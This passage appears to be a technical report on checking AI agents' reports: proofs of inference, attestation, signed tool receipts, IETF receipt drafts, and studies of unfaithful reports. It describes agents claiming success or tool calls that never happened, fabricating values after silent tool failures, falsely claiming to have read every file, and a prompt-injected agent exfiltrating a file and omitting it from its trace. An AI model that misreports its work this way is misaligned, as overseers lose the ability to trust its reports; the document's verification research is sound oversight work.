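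A cryptographic proof of inference addresses this problem. Inference means running a trained model to produce an output, and the model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what it produces. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them in the way a hash fixes a file.
2. The provider runs the model on the prompt and records the intermediate results.
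3. Software expresses the whole calculation as equations and produces a proof that the committed weights and this prompt lead to this output.
4. The checker's software tests the proof at randomly chosen points, where a false step would almost certainly show up. It doesn't need to rerun the model.

In a zero-knowledge proof, the checker learns that the statement is correct and nothing else about the weights. Companies that keep their weights secret need this property.

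Cryptographic proofs of inference take less computation than they used to, but they still take a lot. The table compares three systems. The figures for zkLLM come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and those for the other two come from Solberg (2026), in *Sable*. A token is a word or part of a word. The tests used different hardware and lengths of text, so the times are only roughly comparable.

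| System | Model tested | Proving speed | Proof size | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 388.3 seconds for one inference | 183 kB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion weights | About 111 tokens a second in batches | About 18.8 MB | Yes |

Proving an answer with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing it and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. Checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core. Sable's proofs reveal some of the intermediate values, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights. Solberg therefore recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

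Sable's proofs also cover a slightly different model from the one most people run. Rounding in ordinary inference varies with the hardware, so Solberg uses exact whole-number arithmetic instead. The original and whole-number versions give the same most likely next token at 86.3 per cent of positions in a test text. A provider that wants to use these proofs must therefore serve the whole-number version to its customers.

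Anthropic's FlashProve handles a much larger model and hides its weights. But by default each proof checks only one new token, and the system doesn't check random sampling, the usual way of choosing among likely tokens. According to Song, proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server takes to read the same prompt.

Faster methods check only a sample of the calculation. The one in *Towards Verifiable AI* took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the record of a run and a fraction of a millisecond to reveal each sampled value, while zkLLM took more than six minutes. However, checking less weakens the guarantee. In Song's design, which also uses sampling, a provider could skip just under half of the computation at the default settings and still pass every time. Song chose that threshold to catch wholesale cheating, such as a switch to a cheaper model, and a stricter threshold takes more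 computation.

In September 2026, Ansari found that none of the four vendors offered proofs of inference and estimated that the method needed roughly five to ten more years of research. FlashProve's results on a model with 400 billion weights make that forecast look too cautious, although few customers would pay dozens of times the usual price for a routine report.

An agent's report needs more than one such proof. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing systems prove a single inference, while an agent alternates between inferences and tool calls, so a dishonest provider could run the advertised model but feed it invented search results.

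### Hardware attestation

Attestation relies on a chip with a protected area that the server's owner can't read or change. When software loads there, the chip computes the software's hash and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The checker verifies the signature using the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with the expected software's hash. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, a genuine chip loaded the expected software. To connect a particular report to a particular model, the attested data must also cover the weights, the prompt and the output. Ansari found no vendor that issues such certificates for individual outputs.

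Attestation avoids the heavy computation of cryptographic proofs because the chip doesn't have to prove each calculation. Its main drawback is that it depends on particular hardware and its maker. Song notes that checkers must trust the manufacturer's keys and internal software, and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from signals such as timing. The method also excludes some processors that AI companies use, including Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia doesn't claim to protect its H100, a common AI chip, against sophisticated physical attacks. This matters because the provider under suspicion often has the chip in its own building.

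The hardware is already on sale, and Google rents out protected machines, but none of the four vendors in Ansari's survey let customers of their model services obtain an attestation. Ansari attributes this to product decisions and expects the vendors could provide attestations within two to three years if a regulator required it. Meanwhile, an organisation that wants attested reports can run an open model on such hardware by renting it.

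### Activation fingerprints

A third approach is to record traces of the model's internal calculations. As a model processes text, it produces large sets of intermediate numbers called activations, which differ from model to model. *TOPLOC* (2025) saves the 128 largest values from the final set once every 32 tokens, encoded compactly as 128 coefficients. Storing the final activations in full for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, would take 8,192 bytes per token. If each coefficient takes two bytes, TOPLOC needs about eight bytes per token.

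With TOPLOC, a checker runs the same model on the same text and compares the results. Graphics processors can give slightly different numbers for the same calculation, so TOPLOC accepts small differences. This makes it practical with ordinary hardware, but Solberg describes the check as approximate and statistical rather than an exact proof.

The greater limitation is that the checker needs the model's weights and the full text the model received, including any hidden instructions, and a customer of a closed model has neither. Fingerprints therefore suit open models. For example, a company that rents computers from strangers can use fingerprints to check whether they ran the model it paid for.

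### A model can correctly compute a false answer

Proofs, attestation and fingerprints all check how a text was produced, so they don't detect factual errors. When the water agent averages the wrong column and reports 40 instead of 4, the model's output still follows from its weights and input. A proof of inference will therefore verify, the chip will attest to the right software and the fingerprint will match.

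The input can also be at fault. If an employee types "write that the average is 4" without opening the spreadsheet, the model will probably comply, and a proof of that inference would be valid whatever the laboratory had measured. The truth of what external tools return is also explicitly outside the scope of Song's design. A checker who can read the whole prompt may notice such an instruction, but verifying the proof doesn't include that check.

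Knowing which model produced a report is still useful to someone who has evidence about that model's reliability. If the utility has tested one model on a hundred old spreadsheets and found two errors, that record is little help in judging a cheaper model that the provider has quietly substituted. With proof that the tested model produced the new report, the utility can apply the record to it, but still won't know whether this particular report contains an error.

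### Vendors' signatures on tool calls

Ansari's survey of four vendors, based on documentation from May 2026, lists two as signing their agents' tool calls. Anthropic signs the reasoning blocks its Claude models produce before they act. Google signs the reasoning and tool calls of its Gemini 3 models, and Gemini 3 Pro rejects the next request if a required signature is missing. OpenAI checks that tool calls have the right structure but doesn't sign them, and Amazon keeps logs without a signature for each call.

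These signatures protect a continuing conversation. The customer's software sends earlier reasoning and tool requests back to the provider with each new step, and the provider uses the signature to confirm that nobody has altered them. Only the provider can perform that check, so the signatures have the same limitation as a MAC for an outside auditor, who would have to ask the provider whether a signature is valid and trust the answer.

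Ansari rates the method as deployable because of these two products, but notes that neither yet has a form that third parties could verify. A second rater placed the method one step further from readiness. Ansari's rating is also generous because Anthropic's signature covers the reasoning around a tool call, and Google's covers the request, but neither shows what the tool returned. Showing that would require a receipt from the tool or from the software that ran it.

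## Confirming that tools were called and what they returned

If the water utility's agent writes "I opened the laboratory's spreadsheet and averaged 300 readings", the model may have written this without the runtime ever opening a spreadsheet. Checking the claim requires a record that the model couldn't have written, showing both the request to the tool and the result. A tool receipt is such a record, and its value as evidence depends largely on who made it.

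### Why the agent's account and its operator's logs are weak evidence

Asking the agent whether it made the call adds little, because the same model produces the answer. Maxwell describes cases where a tool call returns an error, times out, fails a format check or never runs, but the model still reports success. This can happen without any intent to deceive.

Monitoring products such as Langfuse and LangSmith keep a trace, a step-by-step log of an agent's work. According to Figuera, they collect the trace from inside the agent's process, so the code that misbehaves also writes the log. For example, an agent that follows instructions an attacker hid in a web page could send the attacker a file and leave that step out of its trace.

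The organisation that runs the agent can also change the log. For example, a utility could hide that its agent read the wrong column by editing the entry before the regulator asks for it. Hash chains and outside copies protect an entry only after its hash has left the utility's control. Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, notes that when people dispute what an agent did, the evidence usually comes from whoever ran it.

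Traces are still worth keeping, because they contain the prompts and reasoning that receipts leave out. Figuera suggests comparing the two. If a call appears in the trace but the service that supposedly received it issued no receipt, someone should find out why.

### What a tool receipt contains

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes NabaOS, a system whose runtime writes a receipt for every tool call. The runtime adds a MAC made with a secret key that the model never receives, so the model can't produce a valid receipt for a call that didn't happen. In Basu's example, an agent searches a mailbox for messages from Alice and finds three. The receipt has these fields:

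| Field | Value in the example | Use to a checker | Covered by the MAC as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique code | Ties a claim to one particular call | Yes |
| Tool name | email_search | Shows which tool ran | Yes |
| Input hash | SHA-256 of the search terms in canonical form | Confirms a stored copy of the request | Yes |
| Output hash | SHA-256 of the raw result | Confirms a stored copy of the result | Yes |
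| Result count | 3 | Tests numbers in the answer | No |
| Extracted facts | Sender "Alice", subject "Deadline update" | Tests names and other details in the answer | No |
| Time | 23:46:40 UTC on 18 February 2024 | Places the call in order | Yes |
| Duration | 150 milliseconds | Shows how long the call took | No |
| MAC | A check value | Shows that a holder of the key made the receipt | Not applicable |

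A checker can use the hashes to confirm an exact copy of the request or result, but can't read details such as a sender's name from them. Software can instead compare the count and the extracted facts directly with sentences in the agent's answer. Each tool has fixed rules for extracting facts, so the same output always gives the same facts and a checker can repeat the extraction later. An email tool might extract senders and subjects, and a share-price tool might extract prices and dates.

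### One email search from request to verification

In Basu's design, the search goes through six stages:

1. The user asks the agent to check for messages from Alice.
2. The runtime runs the search, receives three emails, and writes and stores the receipt.
3. The runtime gives the model the user's request, the raw result and the receipt's identifier, but not the key or the full receipt. It also tells the model to label each claim with its type of support and the receipt it relies on.
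4. The model answers, for example, "Alice sent you three emails. She seems worried about the deadline." It labels the first claim as direct tool output and the second as an inference.
5. The verification software finds the receipt, recomputes the MAC, and compares "three" with the count and "Alice" with the extracted facts. For the inference, it confirms only that the search found emails from Alice.
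6. The user sees the answer with trust labels, which range from "Fully Verified" to "Ungrounded".

If the model had written that Alice sent five emails, or none, the claim would conflict with the receipt. An identifier that matches no stored receipt means the model invented the call. Since the runtime makes exactly one receipt per call, the software can also list calls that the answer omits, such as a second search with an inconvenient result.

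Some agents run entirely on another company's servers, so the customer's runtime never handles their individual tool calls and NabaOS can't issue receipts for those calls. Instead, NabaOS checks the finished answer, for example by fetching the web pages the agent cites.

### Fields that the printed formula leaves out

The MAC formula printed in Basu's paper covers only the identifier, tool name, two hashes and time. Changing the result count therefore doesn't invalidate the MAC, although Basu writes that it does.

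An employee who can edit stored receipts but doesn't have the key could change the count from 3 to 5, and the MAC would still verify because its calculation doesn't include the count. If the agent's answer also gives 5, the software will find that the answer matches the receipt. The employee could replace Alice's name in the extracted facts in the same way. The model can't make these changes itself because it has no access to the stored receipts.

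A checker can close the gap if the runtime has kept the raw search result:

1. Recompute the MAC, which confirms the output hash.
2. Hash the stored result and compare it with the output hash.
3. Count the emails in the result and extract the facts again.
4. Compare both with the receipt.

The count in step 3 is three, which shows that the 5 was altered. This method can't recover the duration, because the search result doesn't contain it. Without the raw result, the checker should treat the count and the facts as unprotected. A designer could avoid this by including every field in the MAC. The utility then wouldn't have to keep confidential emails just to prove how many there were.

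Even with every field covered, a regulator who receives NabaOS receipts from the utility would have to trust the utility, because the utility holds the MAC key. Figuera similarly objects that the operator controls the runtime, so its receipts can't protect anyone from a dishonest operator, though a receipt from a different signer may.

### Receipts from a separate proxy

A proxy is a program that passes messages between two others and can record each message. Maxwell's epistemic-guard is a proxy for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools. The software that hosts the agent starts the proxy in place of each tool server, and the proxy starts the real server, so requests to that server have to pass through the proxy.

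The proxy removes its signing key from the settings it gives to the tool server, because a compromised server could otherwise use the key to forge receipts. If the operator stores the key in a file, the proxy should run under its own user account. Otherwise, other programs on the same computer might be able to read it.

An agent that writes "I have updated the database" needs more support than a record that it sent a request. Epistemic-guard therefore distinguishes four outcomes:

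| What the proxy sees | Recorded as executed | Recorded as successful | What a checker can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool returns a normal result | Yes | Yes | The tool reported success |
| The tool returns an error | Yes | No | The tool reported failure |
| The server rejects the request as invalid | No | No | The server reported that the tool did not run |
| The server crashes during the call | Yes | No | The effect is unknown |

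The fourth outcome needs care because if the server crashes while sending an email, the message may already have gone out, and an agent that tries again could send it twice. Servers can also use their own error codes. When the proxy doesn't recognise a code, it records the call as executed but unsuccessful, even if the server refused to run it.

Maxwell tested ten calls of each kind, and the proxy classified all 40 correctly. Like Maxwell's tampering tests, this was a conformance test, so it doesn't show how often real servers fit the four categories.

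A proxy can also sign a receipt before the tool runs, as with the access decisions in Farley's format. Farley warns against treating "allow" as evidence that the tool ran, a common error in receipt formats. The agent might have received permission to open the spreadsheet but never opened it. To establish that the tool ran, a checker needs a second receipt issued after the call.

If the utility runs both the agent and the proxy, the regulator still has to trust the utility. Pipelock, another signing proxy, has the same limitation, although Figuera reports that its developers plan a version in which an independent third party signs.

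### Receipts from the service that received the call

In Figuera's own protocol, Sello, the service that the agent calls holds the signing key. When the laboratory's server sends the spreadsheet to the agent, it also signs a receipt of what it received and returned. Neither the agent nor its operator has the laboratory's key, so neither can forge or change the receipt.

A Sello receipt lists the agent's identifier, the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the time, and a status of success, error or denied. The service encrypts these details for the agent's owner, the person or organisation the agent acts for, and publishes the encrypted receipt in a transparency log. If the utility rents its agent from a software company, the utility is the owner and the software company is the operator.

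The laboratory needs to know which encryption key belongs to the utility. Sello puts the utility's public key inside the access token, the digital pass that the agent presents when it calls a service. The token's issuer signs it, so the agent can't substitute another key without invalidating it. The utility can later search the log for a hash of the token, check each receipt's signature and decrypt the contents.

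These steps take very little computing time. On a laptop, Figuera's software took a median of about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to check one, not counting the time to send it to a public log. The full signed receipt was 467 bytes.

Adoption is a much bigger obstacle. Figuera reports that no services issued Sello receipts in 2026, and admits that they have no reason to. A legal requirement could change this, and so could a payment system that pays only services that issue receipts. For now, a checker is unlikely to find a Sello receipt for an ordinary report.

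The encryption also limits who can check the receipts. A regulator can't read them unless the utility decrypts them, and if the utility loses its private key, nobody can. Figuera suggests encrypting each receipt for a regulator as well, but hasn't built that feature.

### Receipts with two signatures

xkumakichi (2026), in *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)*, proposes a format with room for two signatures. One comes from the agent that made the call and the other from the "caller", which here means whoever delegated the work to that agent. The service that ran the tool doesn't have to sign, so the format can work with services that have never heard of it.

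For example, a coordinating agent might ask a second agent to translate a laboratory note. The second agent calls a translation tool, writes the receipt and sends its contents to the coordinator for signing. Before signing, the coordinator should check that it delegated this task, which it can do by comparing the tool's name and the hash of the input with its own request. It can also refuse to sign, which leaves a valid receipt with only one signature.

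The second signature makes it harder for an agent to report a job that nobody assigned. It is weaker evidence of what the tool returned, because the coordinator may never have seen the output. If the same company controls both agents and their keys, the two signatures may show only what that company claims.

Figuera describes a project called Signet that comes closer to having both the caller and the tool server sign, because the server signs its response with its own key. But Figuera's comparison table lists Signet as lacking signatures from the receiving service. Given this conflict, a checker who receives a Signet receipt should confirm whose key signed it.

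The table compares the possible signers. The first row covers the Agent Passport System, a project in which the agent itself signs the basic action receipts.

| Who signs | Example | Whom the checker must trust | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Agent Passport System | The agent | It signs a record of a call it invented |
| The runtime | NabaOS | The operator | The operator forges or deletes receipts |
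| A separate proxy | epistemic-guard | Whoever runs the proxy | The agent makes calls that bypass it |
| The service | Sello | The service | The service signs false receipts or issues none |
| The agent and whoever delegated the work | XAIP | At least one of the two, acting independently | Both sign without having checked the result |
| The agent's side and the service | Signet | At least one of the two, acting independently | The two sides collude |

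The right source of receipts depends on whom the checker suspects. Receipts from the runtime or a proxy may be enough to catch a model's mistakes in a company's own reports. In a dispute between the utility and its regulator, a receipt from the laboratory is much stronger evidence.

### The state of the IETF drafts

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to it, and a draft expires after six months unless the author replaces it. Several authors have submitted receipt formats, but none of these is a standard:

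- Farley's Acta format reached version 03 in August 2026, and that version expires on 2 March 2027. It covers access decisions and several other kinds of record. Most of the software that Farley lists for it comes from Farley's own company and project.
- The XAIP format reached version 03 on 2 July 2026 and expires on 3 January 2027. The IETF's page for xkumakichi's draft lists it as an individual submission, with no publication stream assigned.
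- AER-1, by Brennan Zambo, had reached version 26 by 20 November 2026, when Maxwell consulted it. Epistemic-guard gave the right result on all 58 of the official test receipts that Maxwell used, accepting 22 and rejecting 36.

The IETF's page also lists Toraman's draft, at version 01 since August 2026, as an individual draft. It builds on SCITT, a general design for registering signed statements in transparency logs. The IETF published SCITT as RFC 9943 in June 2026, which gives Toraman's receipt format a firmer base, but the format itself is still a proposal.

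The drafts overlap a good deal. In *Agent Action Receipts*, Sahu (2026) acknowledges that earlier drafts already describe signing agents' records and linking them in a chain. In another draft from April 2026, also on the IETF website, the operator issues the records and an independent custodian keeps the log.

Two genuine receipts for the same call may not match. If a tool returns the word "hello", XAIP hashes only the five letters and gets a value beginning 2cf24dba, while a format that includes the quotation marks gets one beginning 5aa762ae. Versions of the same format can also differ. Some older XAIP software kept only 16 of a hash's 64 characters, which the current draft forbids.

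Converting a receipt can also remove some of its protection. When epistemic-guard exports a receipt to AER-1, the original signature and sequence number stay in epistemic-guard's log. An auditor who receives only the exported file should ask for that log too. Organisations that store receipts should record the format and version of each one.

### How a valid receipt can mislead

All of these designs can produce a valid receipt for false data, for example when a laboratory employee types 40 instead of 4. In Basu's tests, few errors received NabaOS's top trust label, and most of those that did came from tools that had returned wrong data. Basu warns that an attacker who controls a tool could exploit this to get false claims labelled "Fully Verified".

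The same problem affects physical actions. Suppose an agent tells a control system to close a valve, and the system reports that the valve has closed. Toraman separates three questions about such an action: whether a named person approved it beforehand, what the machine reported afterwards, and whether the physical effect occurred. A receipt of the machine's report helps answer the second question, but the third requires an inspection or a reading from a separate sensor.

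### Missing receipts

An agent may be able to bypass the proxy, so a missing receipt doesn't show that no call took place. Epistemic-guard handles only tool servers that use a local connection, so the operator needs extra software to cover remote ones.

The simplest protection is to remove the agent's other routes to outside services. If the agent needs them, the operator can monitor them separately. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a system in which separate programs capture tool traffic, commands and file changes. After the session, another program, rather than the agent, compares these captures with the agent's own record and scores how well they match.

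Receipts can also go missing because someone withholds them. A laboratory may prefer not to sign a record of its own mistake, and an operator can delete receipts that it stores itself. If the regulator needs receipts from the laboratory, the contract should require them, so that a missing one counts as a breach.

### Collusion, repeated receipts and stolen keys

If the laboratory and the utility colluded, they could sign a receipt for a water test that nobody carried out, and both signatures would verify. Figuera suggests looking for receipts from other services that a real action would have involved. A real test might also have left records with a courier and a payment company, so to fake one, the laboratory and the utility would need those companies to join the deception. Checking for these receipts makes fraud harder but doesn't rule it out, because some actions involve only one service.

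The number of valid receipts may not equal the number of calls. A dishonest service can create extra receipts for one event by encrypting and signing it again. Under Sello's rule, receipts count as one event if they share a signing key, token, action, input hash, output hash and time to the nearest second. XAIP can instead undercount calls because its receipts have no unique identifier, so two real calls with identical details, including the millisecond and running time, produce identical receipts.

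A thief who steals a signing key can forge receipts that pass every signature check. With NabaOS, the thief could also give them any date, because the runtime supplies the time. Sello limits the damage by relying on the public log's time. Checkers reject any receipt logged after the service revokes the key. Receipts logged between the theft and the revocation remain doubtful because some may be forged.

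Replacing a key can also make genuine receipts fail verification if the signer removes the old key from its public record. Under XAIP, checkers are supposed to use the signer's current keys, and receipts don't identify which key signed them. An organisation that needs to check receipts years later should therefore keep the old public keys.

### Using a receipt to locate an error

A receipt helps with fact-checking because it fixes what the tool returned. Suppose the utility's report gives an average lead level of 40 micrograms per litre, and a second laboratory finds that the true figure is 4. The checker obtains the receipt for the calculation, along with copies of its input and output that match the hashes. The records could lead to different explanations:

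- If the tool returned 4, the error arose after the call, when the agent or an editor wrote the report.
- If the tool returned 40 and the request named the wrong column, the agent made a bad request.
- If the request was right and the tool still returned 40, the fault lies in the calculation software or the laboratory's data.
- If there is no receipt, the model may have invented the figure or obtained it through a call that nobody recorded.

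The correction depends on which explanation is right. Rewriting a sentence fixes the first error, but a fault in the laboratory's data could affect every report that used the same spreadsheet.

This works only if someone has kept the inputs and outputs. Sello and XAIP receipts contain only hashes of both, while epistemic-guard keeps the request in readable form and hashes the output. With an epistemic-guard receipt, the checker could see that the agent had asked for the wrong column even if the result was lost. The checker might recover a very short output, such as "40", by hashing likely answers, but not a 300-row spreadsheet. The runtime should therefore store the full result with its receipt.

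## Comparing the report with the record of the work

Receipts and logs establish what an agent's tools did. To find out whether the report is faithful, someone has to compare its claims with that record one at a time. The comparison has four steps:

1. Split the report into separate claims about what the agent did and what it found.
2. For each claim, find the record of the same action on the same file and version.
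3. Compare the claim with the stored request and result, and label it.
4. Read the remaining records for errors, skipped files and inconvenient results that the report leaves out.

Suppose the water agent's log shows that it read 200 of the spreadsheet's 300 rows and ran a calculation that returned 4. Four sentences in its report could receive four different labels:

| Label | Claim in the report | What the log contains |
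|---|---|---|
| Supported | "The calculation gave an average of 4." | A calculation that returned 4 |
| Contradicted | "I analysed all 300 readings." | A request for only 200 rows |
| Inferred | "Old pipes are the likely cause." | Higher readings in districts with older pipes |
| Unsupported | "Levels have fallen since last year." | Nothing about last year |

An unsupported claim may still be true. In Basu's tests of NabaOS, 71.2 per cent of claims with no tool evidence were correct, compared with 23.4 per cent of claims the software rated "Unreliable".

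The right label can also depend on whether the log is complete. Suppose the agent writes that it emailed the laboratory, but the log shows no email. The log contradicts the claim only if the agent couldn't have sent an email without the runtime recording it. Otherwise the claim is unsupported.

A change of method doesn't make a report unfaithful if the agent discloses it. Under the definition in *MCAIR* (2026), an agent that couldn't open the spreadsheet and used a published summary instead would still be faithful if it disclosed this in its report.

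It is usually quicker to check a long log by starting from an important claim and working backwards. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes software that links each conclusion to the actions, files and tests behind it. The software copies the session's records unchanged, but a language model groups them and draws the links. Because the links are an interpretation, a reviewer should open the original record before relying on one.

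### Absences, counts and inferences

"No results found" is supported only if the search worked, returned nothing and covered everything the claim covers. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, examined a research assistant for a historical archive. One of its tools printed "Searched the FULL text" after checking no more than the first million characters. In one document the search term began at character 1,000,072, so the tool found no match. An agent that reported the term as absent would have matched the tool's output but been wrong, because the search showed only that the term did not appear in the first million characters.

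An empty result may also be an unreported failure. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on 688 requests for values that its tools failed to return. When the tool reported an error, the model never made up a value or a false excuse. When the tool returned the status "ok" with the value blanked out, the model did one or the other in 45.3 per cent of cases. A checker should therefore read the returned data as well as the status.

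The overall rate in that test was 14.1 per cent. It fell to 0.87 per cent when the researchers added one sentence requiring the model to state, before answering, whether retrieval had succeeded. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), which covers 3,600 human-labelled responses, also links such instructions to fewer unsupported claims of success.

Counts are easier to check if someone has kept the items. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that created four to-do files and reported that the total had risen from 6 to 14. A listing of the folder showed ten. The agent had created the four files, so only the total needed correcting, but the wrong number was also in a project file that later sessions might have relied on.

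A report is unfaithful when it presents an inference as an observation. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an audio player produced no sound, and a preliminary assessment suggested that one component might not be receiving audio. The agent's final report stated as fact that this component's output "doesn't carry audio data". No test had isolated the component, so the record supported only the claim that it "may be the cause".

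### What goes wrong in real reports

Yang and colleagues took their cases from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. To find clear errors, they looked for reports that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. They sorted 339 such claims into four categories:

| Kind of error | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
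| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong copy of a project. |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | An agent reported "All clean" when the retained output showed only that a code checker had run. |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | An agent claimed that a program prints no completion message in trial mode, but a user's trial run had printed one. |
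| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent called a new version "deployed and healthy" on the basis of a health check of the old one. |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some claims belong in two categories. They include only errors that users noticed, so errors that are harder to notice may be more common than the table suggests.

Many of these reports described work the agents had really done. The agent that wrote "Done" had passed 225 tests before it sent the changes to the wrong place. Another agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program, saw it start in 19 milliseconds and assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung on the next attempt. An accurate report would have described the test and noted that nobody had yet tried the plugin in the real program.

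Sorting out a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded computer time. The median time was 5.6 minutes, so a few long cases raised the average.

### How often agents claim to have read everything

OverclaimBench is a set of five tasks that test for one common overclaim, falsely claiming to have read every file. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to review 100 to 519 files, write a one-page brief and describe the scope of the review. The tasks included a security audit and a check of 240 mathematical proofs. The researchers planted one to four defects in each set of files.

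The researchers used ordinary software to determine which files the agent had read. The software searched the tool results for lines that appeared in only one file, and counted a file as read if it found at least one of that file's unique lines. An AI judge then received the agent's report and the list of unread files, and decided whether the report falsely claimed a complete review, didn't mention that some files were unread, or admitted it.

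Smyth and colleagues collected 1,140 runs from 12 models. In 774 of them, or 67.9 per cent, the agent left at least one file unread. In its reports on those runs, the agent claimed a complete review in 409 cases, did not mention the unread files in 213 and admitted to them in 152. The researchers count the first two groups as misleading, which together make up 80.4 per cent of these reports. The rate ranged from 59.0 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna.

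In one extreme case, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported reading all of them in full. Other reports misled without saying anything false. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had never opened 85 of them. In one of its honest runs, Claude Opus 5 reported reading 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and called the unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

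Agents that opened every file missed 32.4 per cent of the planted defects, those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 per cent, and those that admitted a gap missed 76.8 per cent. Agents missed defects mainly because they hadn't read the relevant lines. They reported 83.2 per cent of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and 1.8 per cent of the others. The false claim is harmful because it gives readers no reason to look again.

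In a separate experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of subagents, which are agents that take on part of the work. Requiring subagents reduced the number of misleading reports from 276 to 183 out of 600, because far fewer reviews were incomplete. However, the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7 to 93.8 per cent, so a reader who knew that a review was incomplete had even less reason to trust its account of what the agent had read.

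When the researchers ran the AI judge eight times on each incomplete review, it gave the same verdict every time in 91.1 per cent of cases. This consistency doesn't show that the verdicts were right, although the judge had much less to work out because it was given a computed list of unread files. The tasks are a bigger limitation. The researchers made them demanding because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they warn against applying the rates to all agent work.

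### Why the published rates are not comparable

Yang and colleagues measured how common unfaithful reports are in ordinary use by drawing a separate random sample of SWE-chat sessions and selecting one report from each. One researcher compared the reports with the logs, and another verified the labels. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24 per cent) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

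It would be a mistake to conclude that agents are about twice as unreliable in OverclaimBench, because the two percentages measure different things:

| | OverclaimBench | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the reports | Five demanding tasks set by researchers | Developers' everyday sessions |
| Errors counted | False claims to have read every file, and silence about unread files | Any claim about the work that the record contradicts or that goes beyond it |
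| Reports in the denominator | The 774 incomplete reviews | All 435 reports |
| Result | 80.4% | 37.24% |

Dividing OverclaimBench's 622 misleading reports by all 1,140 runs aligns the denominators and gives a rate of 54.6 per cent. The other differences remain. OverclaimBench counts silence as misleading, which raises its rate, but leaves out every other kind of error, which lowers it.

Yang and colleagues' figure of 37 per cent may be too low even for their own sample. They left a claim unresolved when they couldn't settle it from the surviving records, and they counted a report with only unresolved problems as having no unfaithful claim. The sample also covers only public projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs, so the figure may not apply to a company's own agents.

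### What a report leaves out

A report can be faithful and still omit most of the work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, September 2026) compares the plans, logs and final reports in 5,851 SWE-chat sessions. On average, a report mentioned 9.4 per cent of the agent's actions.

This figure mostly reflects the length of the reports. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. The method matched each claim to at most one action, so a four-claim report could cover at most 7 per cent of a 59-action session. A sentence such as "I updated every test file" counted as one action however many files the agent had changed.

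The comparison with plans is more useful to a checker. Reports resembled the log when agents kept to their plans, but the further agents departed from their plans, the more their reports resembled the plan instead. The measure itself produces part of this pattern, because if the log contains the whole plan in order, no report can match the plan better than it matches the log. The researchers also reduced every action to one of six broad types, such as reading or writing. The result is therefore only moderate evidence that reports come to resemble abandoned plans, but it suggests a simple check. A checker can list the planned steps that are missing from the log and see whether the report claims any of them.

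Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared some claims with the logs by hand. In one report, an agent wrote "All tests pass", but it had only searched the test files, not run them. In another, an agent claimed to have pushed changes to a shared server, but the log contained no such command. The checker should look in the log for the action that established a claimed outcome.

### How well automated checkers perform

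Comparing every claim by hand is slow, so several researchers have built software to do it. FaithDetector, by Yang and colleagues, gives the GPT-6 Astra model a report, the log up to that point and guidance based on their error categories. They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports they had labelled, alongside a baseline that simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims.

FaithDetector caught 87.0 per cent of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9 per cent of its flags were right. The baseline caught only 59.7 per cent of the unfaithful claims. FaithDetector's macro-F1 was 93.06 per cent and the baseline's was 80.42 per cent, but these scores are less informative for someone looking for errors. An F1 score combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are right. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims, so good results on faithful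 claims, which are easier, raise it.

In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down, but the code used a "Load more" button. FaithDetector detected this error, which the baseline missed. But it also flagged a claim that installing some software had created a particular file. The researchers had accepted that claim because, according to the log, the file hadn't existed before and the installation, which normally creates it, had succeeded. They caution that their labels may share some of the detector's errors, which would make the scores too high.

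NabaOS compares claims with receipts made by the runtime. Basu tested it by inserting 1,200 errors into otherwise correct answers, 200 of each kind:

| Inserted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong name, price or other detail | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference stated as an observation | 82.3% |
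| A web source the agent never opened | 78.4% |

NabaOS works best where it can look up a receipt. It relies partly on the model to label its own claims accurately when recognising inferences, and 8 to 15 per cent of answers, depending on the model, had no labels.

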